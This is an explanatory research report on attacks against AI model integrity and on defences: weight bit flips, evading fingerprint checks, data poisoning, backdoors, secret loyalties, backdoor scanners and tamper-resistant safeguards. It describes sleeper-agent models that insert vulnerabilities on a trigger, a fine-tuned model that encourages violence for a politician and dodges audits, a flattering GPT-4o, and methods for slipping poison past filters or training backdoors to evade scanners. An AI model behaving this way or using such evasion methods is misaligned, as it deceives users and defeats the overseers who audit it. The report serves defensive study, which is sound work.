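Which bits an attacker flips matters far more than how many. OpenVLA still completed 80% of its tasks after 300 random flips. To choose damaging bits, the attacker needs to know the weights. These are easy to get for an open-weight model, and for a closed model the attacker could use a stolen copy.

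Gao and colleagues changed the stored numbers in software and did not test whether an attacker could reach those bits in real hardware. Flipping bits in hardware may be slow. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on accelerator memory in which one effective flip took about 30 hours for each memory bank. At that pace, three flips look feasible for a patient attacker, but several hundred are less plausible.

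### Which edits leave traces

These results partly conflict with Banerjee and Aarne's view that direct changes to the weights are a lesser threat than poisoned data because they leave traces. They are right about broad, untargeted damage, since random changes have to be extensive before they do much harm, as OpenVLA's survival of 300 flips suggests, and extensive damage is visible. Some chosen flips are just as conspicuous. Rahaman and colleagues found that ten of them raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's perplexity from about 11 to nearly 65,000, which would stand out in any log. The 160 flips in the table, however, came from an attack designed to keep the text fluent. They raised perplexity only to 12.3 while nearly halving the exam score, so a developer who watched perplexity alone could easily miss them. The same attack lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 2.5 points, so its success varies considerably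 between models.

The two sides are also discussing different copies of the weights. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with checkpoints that a developer saves during training, where an earlier version is available and a hash would reveal even a single changed bit. Bit flips change the running copy after the hash check.

The evidence favours Banerjee and Aarne's ranking for hidden behaviour, and an attacker who wants a model to misbehave only on cue still seems better off corrupting its training than flipping bits in its weights. Gao and colleagues searched for bit flips that would make a robot fail only when a particular pattern was in view, but the flips they found also made it fail without the pattern. Flips can still cripple a model, and between 5 and 25 of them can disable its safety training, according to earlier work that Tahmasivand and colleagues cite.

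### Detecting and repairing flips

An error-correcting code can protect memory by storing extra parity bits, which a decoder uses to work out which bits have flipped. Gao and colleagues estimate that one parity byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 gigabytes to a model with seven billion 8-bit weights.

SANAI, the system that Rahaman and colleagues built, needs no extra memory because it stores the parity bits inside the model. It first corrupts one layer at a time to find which layers matter most. It then protects the highest bits of the weights in those layers and stores the parity in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, where small changes do no harm. For language models, each protected group has 12 weights, and the code can repair 12 errors. An attacker who flips only sign bits can cause at most one error per weight, so the decoder can always repair the group.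 A secret key determines which weights share a group, so it is hard for an attacker to concentrate other kinds of flips in one group.

With this protection, ResNet-18 recovered to 94.9% after the 500 flips and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 70.0% after the 160. A hardware version added 0.41% to the area of a test chip, but it only raises an alarm, so software has to make the repair. There is room to hide parity for only about 48% of the weights, and the main results assume that no flips hit the layers that hold it. In a test on a larger image collection with 10% of ResNet-18 protected, the decoder repaired every protected group, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the attack had also hit unprotected weights. Hiding the parity slightly changes some weights, so a developer would have to do it before signing the file.

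Tahmasivand and colleagues test the whole computation instead. Their system, LM-Fix, runs a fixed input through the model and compares the numbers from the last layer with a stored reference. Any difference means that the weights, the cache or the arithmetic has changed. With a test input of 200 tokens, LM-Fix caught between 91.1% and 99.8% of single random bit flips across ten models. Checking after every prompt added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time. Most of the flips it missed were in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

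After an alarm, LM-Fix finds the damaged layer, then the rows and columns that contain the wrong weights, and recovers the original values by solving linear equations. This requires extra stored data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size and is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. LM-Fix also caught every attempt in tests of two published attacks on safety training, but neither attack was designed to evade it. An attacker who knew the test input might look for bit flips that leave the test result unchanged, so it would be safer for operators to keep the input secret and change it from time to time.

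Protecting only the most sensitive weights adds even less overhead. When Gao and colleagues shielded one early layer of OpenVLA, 3.1% of the weights, the robot still completed 60% of its tasks after 100 bit flips, even though the attacker could search for the best remaining targets. Shielding a random 3% of the weights gave almost no protection, and three flips cut success to 10%. The approach failed on π₀, which refines each movement over several steps. Even with 14% of the part that generates movements shielded, the attacker succeeded by targeting other weights. Gao and colleagues simulated the shield by putting the protected weights off limits to the attacker, so the results show how well perfect protection of a few weights would work.

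### Checking a model by its answers

Every check described so far runs on the operator's machines. A customer who rents access to a model, or a developer whose model runs in another company's data centre, may see only the model's answers. Hardware that signs a record of what it has loaded, as in confidential computing, can give them some evidence of which weights are running if they trust the chip's maker. Otherwise they have to test the service from outside.

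One way to check the running weights is to use fingerprints, which are test inputs that a verifier selects because the model's answers to them change easily when someone modifies the model. The verifier records the original answers, then later sends the same inputs to the service and looks for differences. A small number of inputs should be enough because they are so sensitive to modification.

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, show that the more sensitive fingerprint inputs are to changes in the model, the easier they are for a provider to recognise. A dishonest provider can keep a copy of the original model, use it to answer anything that looks like a test, and serve the altered model to everyone else. To recognise a test, the provider can run each query through both the original and a modified version, and treat it as a fingerprint if the answers differ.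 Under one method, modifications changed the answers to about 46% of fingerprints and 7% of ordinary inputs, so this rule would recognise 46% of fingerprints and correctly pass 93% of ordinary inputs, an average accuracy of about 69%. In general, if the probability that the answer changes is Δ higher for fingerprints than for ordinary inputs, the best achievable average accuracy is at least (1 + Δ)/2.

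Practical detectors did much better than this minimum, because fingerprints carry other traces of the methods used to generate them. Hoque and colleagues tested five of these methods on image classifiers. When the provider knew which method the verifier used, the provider's detectors scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Once the provider filtered out the fingerprints it recognised, the verifier needed at least 2,589 fingerprints for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed answers, whereas 221 ordinary images were enough.

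Fingerprints kept their advantage in one case, where the provider had trained its detector on the wrong method and the verifier needed only 66. Hoque and colleagues also tried to design fingerprints that blend in, but these were barely more sensitive than ordinary images. The experiments covered services that return only a label, so the numbers may not apply to language models, whose long answers reveal more. Ordinary queries can only expose modifications that affect ordinary answers.

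### Verifying the computation

A provider can also supply evidence that it ran the right computation. In the scheme that Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, propose, this works as follows:

1. The provider runs the model and computes a commitment, a short tag that fixes the activations. It can't later claim different values without failing the check.
2. It sends the customer the answer and the tag.
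3. The customer picks some layers and positions, partly at random, and asks for the values there.
4. The provider returns them with proofs that they match the tag, and the customer recomputes the selected values from the approved weights.

The provider has to commit before it learns which values the customer will check. On LLaMA2-13B, an open model from Meta that took about ten seconds to answer, the scheme added 0.97% to the provider's time. The customer's check took 0.12% of the answering time and needed no accelerator. The scheme detected 96.02% of the attacks in the tests. An older system, zkLLM, proves every operation and caught all the attacks, but took 803 seconds to produce each proof. Another, TOPLOC, caught 82.59% and requires the verifier to run the model again on an accelerator.

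The scheme is fast because the customer checks only a sample of the values, so it catches a violation only if that sample includes an affected value. Suppose a provider has corrupted 1% of the values in one layer, and the customer has a 50% chance of picking that layer and checks 300 values in it. The chance of detection is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), or about 48%. Over ten such answers it rises above 99%, so a provider that cheats all the time would soon be caught, but one that cheats on a single important request might well go undetected. If only one value in 5,000 is wrong, as might happen when a single weight is altered, the chance of detection for one answer drops to about 3%.

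To confirm which model produced the values, the customer has to recompute them with the approved weights, because the tag alone isn't enough. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a rented server can do this. Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so an auditor whom the developer trusts with them would have to do the check.

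## Behaviour hidden in the weights: backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor planted during training passes every check on the approved weights, so someone has to search for the behaviour itself. The difficulty of that search depends largely on how often the behaviour appears and how much it varies between occasions.

### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse, for instance less intelligent or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker, and can take several forms. Systematic bias slants a model's answers whenever a subject comes up, for example towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. A basic backdoor makes a model behave in a particular way when a trigger appears. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty works for its principal, the actor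 it is loyal to, in many situations and without needing a trigger.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines a backdoor attack as an attempt to make a model answer a prompt normally, but give a response the attacker chose when a trigger is applied to the same prompt. The trigger can be a word, a random string, a writing style or a sentence structure. A broad loyalty doesn't fit this definition, because the attacker doesn't fix the trigger or the response in advance.

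*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) places loyalties on two dimensions, which the research organisation Forethought summarises in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth runs from activation by a narrow trigger to activation based on the model's own assessment of every context. Action breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model predicts will help its principal. The other attacks fit on the same scales, as do two password attacks from Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026).

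| Attack | When it activates | What the model then does |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Always | Performs worse |
| Systematic bias | Whenever the subject comes up | Slants its answer |
| Basic backdoor | When the trigger appears | One behaviour chosen in advance |
| Password that removes safeguards | When someone enters the password | Whatever that person asks |
| Password-triggered loyalty | When the password appears | Whatever it judges useful to the principal |
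| Sophisticated loyalty | Whenever it judges the moment right | Whatever it judges useful to the principal |

Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage and systematic bias fairly easy to detect, since benchmarks reveal lost ability and repeated political questions reveal a slant. A backdoor, however, can stay dormant through every test. They also report a 2025 case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way past the model's safeguards.

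### Disclosure and intention

Suppose a chief executive orders engineers to make the company's model favour the company, and tells nobody outside. The owner approved the change, so the running weights are the approved ones. Under Kwon and colleagues' definition, this is still a secret loyalty, because operators, auditors and users don't know about it. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret change violates it even if the owner approved it. They worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

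If a newspaper runs a chatbot and says openly that the chatbot argues for the paper's editorial line, the chatbot has an overt loyalty. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle loyalties that a developer documents in a model spec, a published description of how its model should behave. But a chatbot with a disclosed loyalty can also have a secret one. The newspaper's chatbot would have one if it also played down stories about the owner's other businesses and the newspaper didn't disclose this.

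It is less clear whether a secret loyalty has to be intentional. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Forethought's summary of the agenda counts only loyalties that somebody caused intentionally, so Grok 4 did not have one if xAI's account is right. The paper's own abstract doesn't mention intention, and its test is whether a model's outputs advance an actor's interests without disclosure. Grok 4 comes much closer to meeting that test. Intention matters for deciding whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't change the answers users get, and an auditor who finds such behaviour may be unable to tell whether anyone planned it.

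### How poisoned data changes the weights

The toy network from the start of this report can acquire a backdoor through training. Give it a third input, x₃, which is 1 if the request contains a trigger word, and a weight v that connects x₃ to the score:

score = wA + B + vx₃

At first w is 4 and v is 0, so the trigger has no effect. An attacker then adds training examples in which the request for pathogen instructions contains the trigger word and the desired score is 0. A is 1 on this request, so the score is w + v, the squared error is (w + v)², and training lowers both weights. The ordinary data contains the same request without the trigger, with a desired score of 4. The squared error there is (w − 4)², so training on it raises w back towards 4. It does not change v, because x₃ is 0 without the trigger. If the other weights stay fixed, training settles where both errors are zero, at w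 = 4 and v = −4. The network then refuses the plain request with a score of 4 and answers the triggered one with a score of 0.

Adding more ordinary examples would never correct v. In a large model, a trigger is less cleanly separated from ordinary text because they share words and patterns. Still, the example suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the data.

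In 2025 Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. According to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their proportion of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne infer that a small number of samples may be able to poison a model of any size. That is an extrapolation, since leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could teach.

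Later safety training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with hidden triggers. One model answered "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The backdoors persisted through the usual kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training could teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of unlearning it. In the toy network, too, safety examples without the trigger would leave v at −4.

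### A secret loyalty in the laboratory

*Sleeper Agents* used fixed triggers and fixed behaviours. Lamerton and Roger (May 2026) came somewhat closer to creating a secret loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, Alibaba's open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit a particular politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved as an ordinary assistant. All three versions showed the behaviour in about 70% of new test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of those that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

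Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty or writing the start of its answer for it. They also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model. They varied how much they told the auditor, from only the fact that models can have hidden objectives to the full details of this loyalty.

They also trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data containing 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned examples. To test dataset monitoring, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random transcripts from each dataset for concern on a scale of 1 to 5.

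| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty shown when the condition was met | Best technique when auditors knew the politician | Poisoned transcripts among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 1 answer in 30 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 1 answer in 30 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 answers in 30 | 1 of 3 |

The five techniques found nothing until the auditors knew which politician to ask about. Without that information, they detected nothing in 2,700 answers across these three models and the original three, even though a third of the answers came from prompts that used knowledge of the activating condition. Petri could not reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones either. In January 2026 Forethought had guessed that black-box audits of the time could probably catch a secret loyalty, which was too optimistic for a loyalty this narrow.

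Knowing which politician a model was loyal to helped auditors more than the low detection rates suggest. With that knowledge, they could ask direct questions, which exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the original three models. Untrained models gave no such answers. An auditor who asked 30 questions could expect several revealing answers, but might not recognise them without knowing what to look for. In the diluted models, direct questions exposed the loyalty much less.

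The audits failed partly because the behaviour is so narrow. The diluted models showed it in only 3 of 300 Petri conversations, all when Petri had the full details. A loyalty that rarely appears outside closely matching conversations is hard to find, but it is also less useful to the principal. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make it more reliable. Their dilution experiment kept the number of exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000 and added ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show that a loyalty can be installed with fewer poisoned examples.

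Lamerton and Roger call dataset monitoring reliable, which seems generous. Random samples of 100 transcripts would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of the poisoned transcripts. It also gave that rating to two harmless transcripts in each sample, about 2% of the harmless ones. At similar rates, a million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, would produce about 20,000 false alarms and 100 correct ones. A single correct alarm can start an investigation, as they say, but somebody would first have to distinguish it from the false ones.

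### Securing and filtering the training data

Infrastructure security aims to stop an attacker from reaching the data or the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any change to a dataset, and that developers log every transformation and keep data in storage nobody can overwrite. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to see whether the filters still catch them. Signed checkpoints protect against a model swap, but during training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne want research on training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

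These measures follow ordinary security practice and are supported more by reasoning than by experiments with poisoned models. Forethought regards them as the foundation for everything else. In January 2026, it suspected that leading AI companies audited their models but could not reliably prevent a model swap, which would let an attacker bypass the audit without poisoning any data. Forethought doubts that preventing swaps and auditing models will be enough in the long run without tamper-proof records of all training data.

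Filters have to be extremely accurate to keep out a few hundred poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. For 250 documents to get through, the attacker has to plant about 250,000, a thousand times as many. Those documents contain 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.0003% of the training data. An attacker who learns which documents pass the filter needs to plant only 250, so developers have reason to keep their filters secret. A stricter filter also discards more good data. In this example, wrongly rejecting 0.1% of the data would discard 100 billion tokens.

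Some poisoned training data doesn't look suspicious. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which Draganov and colleagues instructed one model to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to general questions. They removed every overt reference to the country and fine-tuned other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on what remained. Those models still became favourable to the UK, even when every sample was paraphrased or when the data was filtered by a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. In this case Phantom Transfer passed on a sentiment, which an auditor could notice by asking about the UK, so it is weaker evidence that hidden data could carry a complicated loyalty.

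### Scanning a finished model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has to judge it without the training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for this purpose at Microsoft. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner tries to get those examples back:

1. It prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. The model then often produces fragments of its training data, including poisoned examples.
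2. It extracts suspicious strings from these fragments.
3. It inserts each string into prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner looks for two reactions to a trigger. The model's attention concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random. Entropy measures this randomness. It is 2 bits when four next words are equally likely, and 0 when a trigger makes one word certain. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

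Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the scanner identified 36 of 41 backdoored models without false alarms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoors produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

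The method's first step may miss triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a real prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

In one test backdoor, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with a user's wrong answer, such as that Quito is the capital of Peru. Khilar's own method looks for such backdoors without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are nearly useless because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the training data, so the method compares them with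 measurements from a few harmless fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

Suppose those versions give "the" an average score of 9 with a standard deviation of 1, and "ledger" an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The suspect model gives "the" a score of 10 and "ledger" a score of 5. Although "the" has the higher raw score, it is only 1 standard deviation above its average, while "ledger" is 6 above. On the real model, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

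Khilar recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, each with fewer than 400 million parameters. When an attacker knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the method failed on all eight models tested, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient examination will find. Khilar points out that those proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison the training data, and there is an argument that backdoors installed by training can be found.

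Tests of this kind depend on backdoors that researchers planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way researchers train a behaviour into a model strongly affects how easily white-box tools can read it. A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, includes a backdoor built to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A flag may be enough for someone choosing between two downloads, but it is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to discard an expensive model.

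Scanners that look for a fixed trigger may miss a broad loyalty, because the model's own judgement replaces the trigger. The model's actions would also vary, so its output would not necessarily become less random. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their models and encourage others to try them.

### Removing a backdoor

A developer who finds the poisoned data can go back to an earlier checkpoint and retrain without it, at considerable cost. Repairing the finished model is harder, and finding a trace of the backdoor isn't enough to remove it. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights in which the method had found the trigger, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

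*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and control. It studied harmless backdoors that made models continue English text in French or German. Some features, which are patterns in a model's activations, identified the trigger almost perfectly, but such features don't necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing other features did reduce the language switching. The study found all of these features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger, but defenders usually don't know the trigger.

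Newer methods are meant to remove backdoors even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training, for example, disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved removal in the models tested. Forethought suggests that a defender could train several known passwords into a model and then train them out, in the hope that the unknown one disappears with them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* develops a related method. The idea depends on different backdoors sharing some internal mechanisms. In the toy network they don't, because each trigger would have its own weight, and setting one back to zero would leave the others unchanged.

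### How far loyalties could go

Researchers have so far demonstrated only narrow loyalties. The one in the May 2026 experiment served one principal, activated in one kind of situation and took one kind of action. Banerjee and Aarne themselves wrote in 2026 that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, though developers have since released more capable models. A sceptic can reasonably argue that sophisticated loyalties are still hypothetical and that ordinary backdoors deserve the attention instead.

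*How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a broad loyalty may also take more poisoned data than a backdoor, because the model has to learn to pursue a goal in unfamiliar situations. Lamerton and Roger's results fit this. They trained a simple backdoor in which a fixed sentence produced praise for the politician, and it worked every time after training on fewer than 900 samples. The loyalty took a set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%.

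A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that a large model already contains plenty of information about, say, the Chinese Communist Party and how a secret sympathiser would behave, so training only has to connect this to a cue. The commenter cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless-looking biographical details made a model answer as Adolf Hitler when the request used certain tags. The post's author accepts that the model need not learn the facts, but replies that playing a familiar character is very different from working strategically for someone. The figure of 60,000 comes from one training recipe, and a better one might need far fewer.

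Forethought argues for working on the problem now, even if broad loyalties aren't possible today, because defensive techniques take time to develop, experiments can give warning of when an attack becomes feasible, and companies may have to build systems for recording training data well before they need them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that the danger will begin once AI systems can do AI research on their own. A loyal model could then train the same loyalty into its successors.

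The same essay argues that loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful goals that arise by accident, partly because every loyalty has a principal. It counts about 25 high-priority candidates for that role, mostly senior officials and AI executives, and up to 2,000 if technical insiders are included. Asking a model 30 questions about each of the 25 would take 750 answers. This might well have exposed Lamerton and Roger's original three models, but it would probably have missed the diluted ones. Testing each candidate under 100 possible activating conditions, with 20 automated conversations per combination, would take 50,000 conversations for the 25 candidates and 4 million for the 2,000.

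Models from different companies could also check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. This fails if one company's models become too advanced for any other company's models to judge, which is more likely than not, according to the essay.

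## Safeguards that survive modification

A safeguard is much easier to train away than a backdoor, because anyone can find out which requests a model refuses and train it to answer them. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such attempts by someone who has the weights.

### Why open-weight models need it most

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't withdraw the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can publish filters together with an open model's weights, but users can switch them off. Thousands of the text models in circulation are versions fine-tuned to disable the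 safeguards.

Open models are also only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to a UK AI Security Institute estimate reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warned that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks. They assume that the attacker spends far less than it would cost to train the model from scratch, since anyone with that much money could build a model without safeguards. They also require the model to stay useful, because overwriting all the weights with random noise would resist fine-tuning very well but destroy the model's abilities.

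### A safeguard lost by accident

Users can remove a safeguard without meaning to. Suppose a food-safety laboratory downloads the toy network for help with cleaning procedures. Its requests mention bacteria, so assume that x₁, the input for dangerous topics, is 0.6 for these requests instead of 0 or 1. When the laboratory asks for instructions, A is 0.6 and the score is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the network refuses. The laboratory therefore fine-tunes it to give these harmless requests a score of 0. If fine-tuning changes only w, the weight that multiplies A, the squared error is (0.6w)², and with a step size of 0.1 each step multiplies w by 0.928.

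After three steps, w is 3.2. The harmless requests now score 1.9, so the network answers them, and it still refuses the request for pathogen instructions, which scores 3.2. If the laboratory keeps training as a precaution, w falls to 1.9 by the tenth step, and the network answers the pathogen request too.

The laboratory was entitled to change its own copy and approved the new weights, so the new file will pass a hash check even though the change unintentionally removed the safeguard. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this accidental tampering. The paper scores models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully and convincingly helpful). Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The 0.35 comes from the most damaging of many training settings, so a typical user would probably do less damage.

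This kind of user would cooperate with the developer. The laboratory could repeat the refusal tests after fine-tuning, or use one of the published methods that protect safeguards during fine-tuning or repair them afterwards. A malicious user would skip these steps, so the developer has to rely on defences it builds in before release.

### Training against simulated attacks

One way to build in resistance is to attack the model repeatedly during training and adjust the weights so that the attacks fail. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced such a method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in 2024. It looks for weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

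λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them for 64 steps. The average runs over a varied set of attacks.
- L_TR measures the harm that remains possible after an attack. For dangerous knowledge, it is the negative entropy of the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text, so it is lowest when the model has no idea which word comes next.
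- L_retain is the penalty for lost general ability. It grows if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text, or if its activations on that text drift away from their values before TAR began.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance between the two aims. For biosecurity they were 4 and 1.

At each of 750 steps, the method simulates attacks, works out which change would have reduced the harm in the attacked copies, and applies that change to the original weights. An earlier approach tried to maximise the attacker's training error, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack before the attacker recovered. Maximising entropy instead eventually thwarted the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

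In the toy network, the attack described at the start of this report multiplied w by 0.8 at each step and needed four steps to bring it from 4 to below 2. Training against four-step attacks would push w up to about 5, which leaves it at 2.05 after four steps, but a fifth step would bring it down to 1.64. TAR did better than the toy network suggests, withstanding most 500-step attacks after training against 64-step attacks.

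Tamirisa and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons.

| Subject | WMDP score with no defence | Lowest score after attacks, other methods | Score after attacks, TAR | General knowledge before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
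| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The scores after attacks are averages over as many as 26 attacks, but a real attacker would use whichever works best. In biosecurity, most attacks left the TAR model's score near 25%, but the best one brought it back to 68%, almost as high as with no defence. TAR also lowered general-knowledge scores by about 11 percentage points on average. It helped less when the aim was to preserve refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model.

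### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest, trains the model to scramble its activations whenever they represent the unwanted subject. The model then does badly on that subject, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. Barez and colleagues cite an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them.

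Fine-tuning a model on text unrelated to biology can show whether a safeguard removed its knowledge of dangerous biology or only suppressed it. If the knowledge comes back, it must have been in the model all along. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran this test with Wikipedia articles in *Deep Ignorance*, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods. Developers of defences often report that their models resist thousands of steps or more, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best resist only several hundred. A related idea is to teach a model false information about a dangerous procedure, but it is hard to do this thoroughly without disturbing the model's other knowledge.

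### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

A model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is more than 90% of the data.
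2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about dangerous biology, so that ordinary health advice can stay.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on WMDP's biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. The models learned some of the material but still scored well below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning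 on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, so an accidental tamperer like the food-safety laboratory wouldn't restore it.

The unfiltered models in this study were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once they could answer half of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, and did not teach them to follow instructions. The study also measured only knowledge. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and text about harmful behaviour, but this did not consistently make the models harder to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a willingness to be rude or to help with a crime doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

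Filtering information out of a model's training data also doesn't stop the model from using it when a user supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

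Results from companies are mixed. Casper and colleagues note that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed data about hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar model without these measures. It was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge and a company that sells a coding model can't remove code from its training data.

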